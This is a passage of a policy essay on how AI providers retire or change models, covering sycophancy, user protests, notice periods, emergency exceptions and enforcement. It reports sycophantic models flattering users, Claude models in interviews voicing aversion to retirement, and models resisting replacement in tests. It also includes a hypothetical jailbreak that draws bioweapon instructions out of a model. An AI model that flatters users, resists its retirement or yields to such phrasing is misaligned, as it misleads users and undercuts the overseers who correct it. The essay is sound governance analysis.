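*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, provides experimental support for the first two steps. In two experiments, 1,604 people considered conflicts with others, some from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments were short, so they show how such an attachment might start, but not how strong it becomes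 over a year.

If the argument is right, a protest is weak evidence that a model was good for its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users protest loudly 60% of the time when a company withdraws a good model and 50% of the time when it withdraws a sycophantic one. A loud protest then multiplies the odds that the model was good by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, which raises a 50% chance to about 55%.

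By the same reasoning, a company can't treat a protest as evidence of harm. People also protest when they lose a good tool, and a company that dismissed every complaint as a sign of dependence could never learn that it had made a mistake. Flattery doesn't stop every user from objecting, since some complained about the April 2025 version within days, when the model was at its most flattering.

What users report is better evidence than how upset they are. If someone says that GPT-4o could read shop labels for her, the provider can test the successor on the same labels. "It understands me" is much harder to check, because a sycophantic model would also make users feel understood. For such claims, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the person is sleeping and seeing friends, or what relatives have noticed. Collecting it would require consent, and relatives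 may have their own reasons to dislike a chatbot.

A consultation also misses the people the model has harmed most. Some have died, and others may still believe what the model told them. Their families have sued, so a provider reviewing a model's retirement should consider their allegations alongside its survey of users.

### Is safety sometimes an excuse?

Protesters reply that their losses are real, and that a company can call a change a safety measure when it mainly wants to save money. The losses are well documented in users' accounts of the work and companionship they lost when GPT-4o disappeared, but a company's motives are harder to assess.

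OpenAI didn't give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, so the retirement is a poor example of safety as a pretext. But Small (2026) noted in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that the company was also facing several wrongful-death suits that mentioned GPT-4o. Calling the model dangerous might have helped the plaintiffs. A company can therefore have a reason to hide a safety concern as well as to invent one, and users who hear only the official explanation can't tell which has happened.

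A company's treatment of a model is more informative. Businesses kept GPT-4o in custom assistants until April 2026, and developers could still use the 2024 snapshots. OpenAI would presumably have withdrawn the model everywhere if it had thought it too dangerous for anyone, which suggests that it saw no emergency. OpenAI could reply that those snapshots differ from the version that chat users loved, and that few lonely teenagers use an API.

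Saving money is also an unlikely motive for routing distressed users to a reasoning model, because such models usually do more computation for each answer. Avoiding lawsuits is a more plausible motive. Fear of lawsuits usually favours safer answers, but it can also lead a company to treat every sad conversation as a risk. OpenAI acknowledged in its retirement announcement that its models could be "overly cautious or preachy" and promised to improve this, so users who disliked the newer models for that reason had some justification.

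### What does a delay cost?

A simple formula shows when waiting is dangerous:

added harm = days of delay × users exposed × difference in daily harm rate

The difference is the old model's rate of harm minus the new one's. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured the real rates. "Harm" here means something serious, such as an emergency hospital admission.

Suppose a slight fault causes one extra harm per billion users each day, and a serious fault causes one per ten million. An old model has 300,000 daily users, all attached to it. The default model has 100 million, of whom one million are attached. Suppose also that an abrupt withdrawal seriously harms one attached user in 100,000, and that advance notice would prevent that harm.

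| Model and fault | Extra harms per day | Harms from 60 days' delay | Harms that notice prevents | Longest notice worth giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, slight fault | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 3 | 10,000 days |
| Old model, serious fault | 0.03 | 1.8 | 3 | 100 days |
| Default model, slight fault | 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 100 days |
| Default model, serious fault | 10 | 600 | 10 | 1 day |

Sixty days' notice does very little harm when an old model has a slight fault, but it would be a disaster when a default model has a serious one. If everyone who uses a model is attached to it, the number of users doesn't affect how long the notice should be, because the harm of waiting and the harm of rushing grow in proportion. But most users of the default model aren't attached to it, so a delay exposes 100 million people to the fault to protect the one million who are.

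The middle rows depend heavily on the assumptions. If notice prevented only a third of the harm from an abrupt withdrawal, the longest notice worth giving for the old model with a serious fault would fall from 100 days to about 33. Notice could plausibly be that ineffective, since it may do little for someone who sees no acceptable substitute.

A provider can also reduce the danger while users wait, for example by changing the system prompt, as OpenAI did overnight in April 2025. If such a measure removed 90% of the extra harm, 60 days with the seriously faulty default model would still cause 60 harms, six times as many as notice would prevent. For the old model, the figure would fall to 0.18 harms, and a hearing would be easy to justify.

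The formula so far assumes that the replacement is safer, but a hasty replacement can be worse. Imagine that the default model has the serious fault, and that a rushed successor has an 80% chance of removing it, which would prevent 10 harms a day. There is a 20% chance that the successor has a worse fault, which would add 30. The expected benefit of switching is then:

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2 harms prevented per day

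Each day spent testing the successor now leads to only 2 expected harms instead of 10, and a few days of tests could prevent a much larger mistake. Returning to an earlier version the company already knows is safe avoids this risk, which is one reason OpenAI was right to move so quickly in April 2025.

Giving users notice doesn't have to keep a model in use longer if the provider announces its decision early. OpenAI told developers about GPT-4o's retirement on 18 November 2025. If it had also told subscribers that day, they would have had 87 days' notice instead of 15, without any delay to the retirement.

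### How an emergency exception could work

For a default model with a serious fault, even a week's wait is too long. A process that gives users a say therefore needs an emergency exception, which lets the provider act first and explain afterwards. It could work as follows:

1. Trigger: a named senior employee records the suspected harm and the evidence for it. The exception applies only if waiting for the normal notice period would probably lead to serious injury. Low use, cost and bad publicity don't count.
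2. Measure: the provider uses the least disruptive change that would work. It might edit the system prompt, route some conversations elsewhere or restrict the model to adults before it withdraws the model from everyone.
3. Notice: it tells users on the same day what has changed.
4. Explanation: within two weeks it publishes its reasons. An outside reviewer sees any evidence that is too private or dangerous to publish.
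5. Expiry: after 30 days the measure lapses unless the reviewer agrees to extend it. The provider meanwhile starts the normal process for any permanent change.

OpenAI showed that a two-week deadline is feasible when it published its long explanation on 2 May 2025, four days after it began restoring the old version, though it gave no test results. US drug law also allows a suspension first and a hearing soon afterwards. China's rules for companion services require a provider to act in an emergency but not to explain what went wrong.

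A provider could most easily abuse the exception by interpreting its conditions too broadly. The word "compliance" in OpenAI's existing exception for developers, for example, could cover almost any legal inconvenience. A provider could also cite evidence that nobody else may see, or make a temporary restriction permanent by renewing it. The reviewer and the expiry date are meant to prevent these abuses, but they will achieve little if the provider can choose and dismiss the reviewer. Publishing how often each provider uses the exception would also help, because a company that declared an emergency at every retirement would soon lose credibility.

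A provider might also avoid using the exception when it should, for fear that a public account of the danger would help people sue. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise leave faults unrepaired. Lawmakers could give similar protection to the explanation a provider publishes after an emergency, while still letting plaintiffs obtain the underlying records.

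Sometimes a government declares the emergency. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the Trump administration issued an export control directive. Pearl (2026) reported in *Expect Claude Fable 5 to Be Turned Back on in a Matter of Days* that someone had sued the United States over the loss of Fable 5. By 26 June the commerce secretary had let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and insiders expected Fable 5 to return the following week. A company's promise to consult its users can't override such an order, but the company could still promise to tell them promptly who gave the order, what it covers and how to object, as far as the law allows.

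### Do retirements make later models less safe?

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 20 November 2026) argues that retiring models harms them and makes future models harder to align. Most arguments about safety and delay instead assume that removing an old model is the cautious choice. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, a small research group, but called it unfinished, and the group's founders had not reviewed the published version.

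The main evidence is Anima Labs' archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their retirement. According to the group, every current Claude model expressed a preference for continuing and an aversion to ending, whatever the interviewer's attitude. Starlight reports that newer models are much less averse than older ones, but suspects that this is a bad sign, because the newer models may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in a way that harms their thinking and emotions.

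An earlier essay by Anima Labs explains how the damage could spread. Each generation of models learns partly from text by and about earlier models. If companies discard models regardless of how they behaved, later models may learn to expect the same and have less reason to cooperate. The essay compares this to a game that the same players repeat many times, where a record of fair treatment makes cooperation easier. Anthropic acknowledges that some models have resisted replacement in tests.

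The interviews are weak support for such a large claim. Language models learn from human writing, which often expresses a fear of death, so a model could write movingly about its own end whether or not it has any lasting aversion to it. Using interviewers with different attitudes reduces the risk that one of them prompted the answers, but every interview still raised the subject of the model's end. All the models also came from one company.

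A deeper problem is that Starlight treats older models' aversion to retirement as evidence that retirement wrongs them, but also treats the decline of that aversion in newer models as evidence that they have been damaged. Anthropic may instead have trained the newer models to be calmer about the subject. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two otherwise identical small models, giving one extra text about retired models, and test whether that one behaves worse. Interviews alone can't show that retirements caused any change in later models.

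Anima Labs also answers the objection that old models become a liability as people find new ways around their safeguards. It argues that newer models are more dangerous if misused because they are more capable. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it does not apply to the harm that families allege GPT-4o caused, which required only a fluent, agreeable model and a vulnerable person.

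Even if Starlight is right, it follows only that companies should retire fewer models, not that users should have a say. A model with no users would have the same claim to continue, and users who were consulted might well favour retiring their model. The argument does give a company that has to act quickly some reason to restrict access to a model rather than withdraw it completely. The company could close a harmful model to the public within a day and keep it running for a few researchers, who could study the fault and test Starlight's theory.

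## Which process suits which change?

Most changes to a model aren't emergencies, so an emergency exception that lets a provider act first covers only a few. Campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed very different processes for the rest.

### What people have proposed

Lai suggests "end-of-life" pathways for models: archives, optional legacy access, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model. An archive needs little more than storage and someone to decide who may use it. Legacy access needs chips to run the old model. Carrying over parts of a relationship would require the provider to export a companion's memories in a form another model could use.

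Wu also wants users to have a "clear procedural role" before a provider makes a major change, but doesn't specify who would take part or how much their views would count. The provider would at least have to announce its plan before the decision was final. Both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it announced the removal as a decision it had already made. Wu acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on which arrangements work.

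In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) made a more specific proposal, asking OpenAI to sell access to GPT-4o as an add-on to existing subscriptions. Users would get a daily allowance of perhaps 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. OpenAI would never modify the model and would keep it in the API. The campaigners wanted a written reply within three weeks.

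An allowance would limit what each user costs, but the plan doesn't account for the chips that OpenAI would have to reserve even if few people subscribed. A frozen model would also keep its faults. The campaigners cite a survey of 645 people as evidence that nothing else will do. Everyone in it who had tried GPT-5.2 said it failed to meet their accessibility needs. This unanimity suggests that the survey mostly reached people already committed to GPT-4o, but OpenAI could still use their answers to decide which tasks to test.

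In its February press release, the #keep4o movement also asked for a public apology and a "Safety Waiver", presumably a form for adults to accept the risks of using GPT-4o without routing. People can accept a risk to themselves, but a waiver signed by the Connecticut man who killed his mother would not have protected her.

The campaign reached the United Nations in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a written submission about #keep4o. The submission argued that AI policy undervalues first-hand accounts because it favours people with institutional backing, technical credentials and connections. The meeting, which had no power over any company, received about 1,600 written contributions, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*. The forum post asked Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, and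 someone replied with a link to Google's feedback form.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that a company can rewrite an AI companion from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold anyone to account. He compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane can't hold Christian responsible for the words Cyrano feeds him. Lange thinks it is wrong, unless something outweighs it, to design a companion that leads people to expect commitment while the company keeps this power. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't remove the company's obligations, but the company doesn't have to keep the companion running forever.

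If Lange is right, the company itself should tell users that a companion is ending, under the name of someone who can answer questions. The #keep4o movement alleges that OpenAI did the opposite in early 2026 by instructing GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed screens in which a companion itself proposes an ending and tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". Such a message could be kind to someone who is ready to stop. But a company that used it after deciding to close the service would be exploiting the user's bond with the companion to make the decision easier to accept.

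Poonsiriwong and colleagues also want endings to be explicit. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, lists further recommendations, including advance notice, gradual "sunset modes" and readable chat exports. An explicit ending is hard to combine with Lai's idea of carrying a relationship over to another model. A provider could offer the export and say plainly that a new model given the same memories will behave differently.

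The most ambitious legal proposal, from *The Land Registry Model*, treats a user's investment in a model's personality as a form of property that providers would register. The user's interest would weaken after about 90 days without use and revive if they returned. To run the register, a company would have to grade people's private relationships with its product, which many users would hate. A more practical idea, drawn from *The Deployment Problem*, is to add to the form that engineers complete before releasing an update. The typical form described in the paper has no fields for telling users, helping them move or assessing the effect on people with long histories, and adding them would take almost no work.

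American legislators have mostly worked on problems other than model replacement. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in state and federal chatbot bills into six groups: transparency about AI, age checks, harmful content, professional licensing, data protection and liability. It has no separate group for notice before a provider replaces a model.

### Matching the process to the change

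The table matches four kinds of change to steps on the ladder from notice to veto. None of them gets a vote or a veto, because either could block a correction that most users need.

| Change | What users get | Why | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retirement | 90 days' notice, reasons, consultation, and legacy access if its users will pay for it | Nothing is urgent, and the provider knows who uses the model | Attached users who want a veto; a provider that wants the chips sooner |
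| Silent update | An end to the silence: a dated note for every material change, plus two weeks' notice and a short period with the old version if the change is noticeable | Updates are too frequent to consult on each one, but people can't respond to a change they don't know about | Engineers who think the notes will help rivals or people trying to evade safeguards |
| Urgent safety fix | Notice the same day, reasons within two weeks, and consultation only on what happens next | Waiting could cause serious injury | Users who suspect a pretext; company lawyers who fear the explanation will help people sue |
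| Closure of a companion service | 90 days' notice, reasons, an export of chats and memories, a refund of unused fees, and consultation on the transition | The provider offers no successor, and the loss may be severe | Creditors who want the money; users who want the service to continue |

OpenAI gave o3's users ninety days' notice. A failing companion company may not be able to afford that much, so it would need to set aside three months' running costs while still solvent.

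Requiring two weeks' notice for noticeable updates also stops providers from avoiding the rule for retirements. If retiring a model required three months' notice and updating it required none, a provider could replace the model without notice by keeping its name. To decide whether a change is noticeable, the provider could show regular users unlabelled pairs of old and new answers. If most of them can tell which is which, it should give the two weeks' notice.

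The three cases below are set in 2027, and all their numbers are invented.

### A little-used model

A provider wants the chips that run an old model. About 40,000 people have used the model in the past 90 days. Keeping it available costs $60,000 a month, plus $4 for each person who uses it.

1. **1 March:** The provider announces that the model will close on 31 May. Recent users get an email and a message in the app, and developers also see a warning in the API's responses. The provider publishes the model's daily and weekly usage, the number of people who could have chosen it, its running cost and the recommended successor.
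2. **8–28 March:** The provider surveys random samples of the model's users and of other subscribers. It has already decided to free the chips, so it asks where the successor fails, whether the date causes problems and what people would pay for legacy access.
3. **12 April:** It publishes the results and answers the main objections. Many users report that the successor garbles long tables, and engineers set out to fix this before the closure. About 9% of the old model's users, or 3,600 people, say they would pay $12 a month to keep it. That would bring in $43,200, but serving them would cost $74,400.
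4. **15 April:** The provider offers a cheaper version, available six hours a day, which cuts the fixed cost to $15,000. Each subscriber would contribute $8 after their own running costs, so it needs 1,875 of them. It asks for deposits, because saying yes in a survey costs nothing.
5. **30 April:** 2,100 people have paid. The provider will open the limited service on 1 June and review it after six months. With only 1,500 deposits, it would have returned the money and closed the model completely.

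The provider gets back about three-quarters of the chips' time. Someone who needs the model all day is worse off and can't stop the closure, but she can complain to an outside reviewer if the provider missed a step. For example, a developer who never received the notice could get another 30 days.

### A warmer personality

In January, a provider made its default assistant warmer. By May, relatives had reported 14 users who cut off friends or stopped taking medicine after the assistant agreed with their plans, and two of these users became suicidal. Fourteen reports aren't enough to show that the new personality was responsible, but in the provider's tests, the warmer version endorsed a harmful plan in 9% of difficult conversations, compared with 3% for the previous version.

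1. **4 May:** The provider uses the emergency exception for conversations with signs of immediate danger, which now get more cautious answers. It tells all users the same day.
2. **6 May:** It announces that a less effusive personality will become the default on 3 June. It publishes old and new answers to the same 20 messages and lets anyone try the draft.
3. **6–20 May:** A random sample of users tests the draft. The provider asks them what is wrong with particular answers, since asking which version they like would favour flattery. It also hears from clinicians and from the relatives who complained.
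4. **18 May:** It publishes its reasons for the emergency measure, including the test results. The reviewer sees the private evidence.
5. **27 May:** It publishes what the testers said. Many found that the draft recommended a helpline whenever someone mentioned a death, so the provider corrects this. Others miss hearing that their ideas are brilliant, and it explains why it won't bring that back.
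6. **3 June:** The new personality replaces the old one on the day the emergency measure would have lapsed. Users can adjust its humour, length and formality.

Nobody gets legacy access, because the old personality is the problem. A subscriber who dislikes the new personality can cancel and get a refund for unused time. Relatives might object that a month is too long, and they would be right if the measure of 4 May didn't work. So the provider should repeat its tests within a few days, and immediately go back to the version before January's if the dangerous answers continue.

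### Dangerous help

On Saturday 10 July, a security researcher tells a provider that a certain way of phrasing requests makes its newest model give usable instructions for a biological weapon.

1. **10 July, noon:** Staff reproduce the problem, and a named senior employee records the evidence. They add a filter, but 4 of 20 test requests still get through.
2. **10 July, evening:** The provider withdraws the model and moves everyone to the previous one. It also cuts off developers, since a person looking for such instructions could use the API. Users learn that the model has a serious safety fault, which model they now have and that their conversations are intact. The notice doesn't describe the phrasing.
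3. **24 July:** The provider publishes the kind of fault, its estimate of how often people exploited it and its reasons for thinking the filter inadequate. The reviewer gets the actual requests.
4. **9 August:** The 30-day limit expires. If retraining has removed the fault, the model returns. If it hasn't, the reviewer can extend the withdrawal while the provider consults users about refunds and the successor. The model stays off throughout.

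Users can't get the model back during those 30 days, however many of them object, but they can ask the reviewer to check whether there was an emergency. If the provider exaggerated the danger to save money, it would have to restore the model, start the ordinary retirement process and refund subscribers for the days they lost. Developers would suffer most, because their products might fail without warning on a Saturday night. A tested fallback model is their best protection, and the provider could help by naming one in advance.

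### Who could enforce it?

A contract is the simplest place to start. A provider could put the 90 days' notice in its consumer terms and promise to pay each affected subscriber a month's fee if it gave less. With a fixed sum, subscribers wouldn't have to prove how much losing the model had harmed them. But the provider writes the terms, and it may have little commercial reason to make this promise, because few people compare notice periods when they choose a chatbot.

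A consumer regulator could act for all users at once. Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, shows one possible approach. It would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice and let the state's attorney general sue after giving the operator 30 days to fix it. That delay would be fine for a missing report, but it would work badly when an operator fails to give notice of a replacement, because the model could be gone before the 30 days ran out, as GPT-4o would have been from ChatGPT. A law on replacement would need to define the fix as restoring the model, or let a court act sooner.

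China also relies on app stores. Latham & Watkins explain that stores must check whether a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and must act against violations, for example by removing the app. App stores could just as easily check for a closure plan, though this would give Apple and Google even more power over smaller companies.

An industry code could set details that are awkward to write into law, such as how to word a notice or draw a sample, and companies could revise it as products changed. But they could also refuse to sign it, or leave when it became inconvenient. A code has more force where a regulator can treat a company's false claim to follow it as deception.

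An independent reviewer is most useful where the evidence is secret, as in the weapons case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), California's AB 2023 would require annual independent audits of companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. An auditor could also check whether notices went out and whether the provider used its emergency exception honestly. But an annual audit might come eleven months after a model was replaced, so emergencies need a reviewer who can respond within days.

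The best combination is probably a notice period in the contract, a regulator that can enforce it and a reviewer for emergencies. The contract and the reviewer don't require a new law.

### Small providers

Keeping the little-used model running for three more months would add $180,000 in fixed costs. A company with two million subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $120 million in that time, so the expense is 0.15% of its revenue. For a company with 20,000 subscribers paying the same price, it is 15%. Either company could avoid most of the cost by announcing the closure three months before it needed the chips, but a small company may not be able to plan that far ahead.

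Small providers could have lighter duties. China's rules set a precedent by requiring a companion service to carry out a further safety assessment when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers above a similar threshold could be required to survey users, publish running costs and maintain access to old models. Companies of any size should give notice of a replacement, explain their reasons and let users export their data, because even a tiny companion app may have very attached users.

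Many small companies also rent their models, so they can't promise more notice than their supplier gives them. A company whose companion app is built on a preview model might get only two weeks' warning. The rule could require the company to pass on a warning within a few days, and to tell customers beforehand that the companion depends on another company's model.

### Fewer models or colder ones

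If every retirement required a consultation, companies might release fewer models. That could suit people who are tired of switching models every few months, but others would miss out on a cheap or specialised model that the provider would otherwise have tried. The process in the table is probably light enough to have little effect on a large company, which already publishes retirement dates and surveys its customers.

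Companies might also try to prevent attachment, for instance by making a chatbot more formal or limiting what it remembers. Some lawmakers and campaigners want this anyway. China's Measures forbid services from inducing emotional dependency, and Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a template for American legislators, includes design requirements on emotional dependence and limits on using personal data for companion-like features. This approach is also compatible with Lange's argument, since a company that doesn't encourage people to expect commitment has much less to answer for when it changes the model.

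But memory and warmth are useful to people who never become dependent. The freelance translator wants a model that remembers how her clients like their contracts, and a widower may reasonably prefer a kind answer to a formal one. A company could keep both features and stop practices that mainly deepen the bond, such as having a companion chatbot plead with users not to leave. If it made its chatbot cold just to avoid giving three months' notice, it would probably lose more in subscriptions than the notice would have cost.
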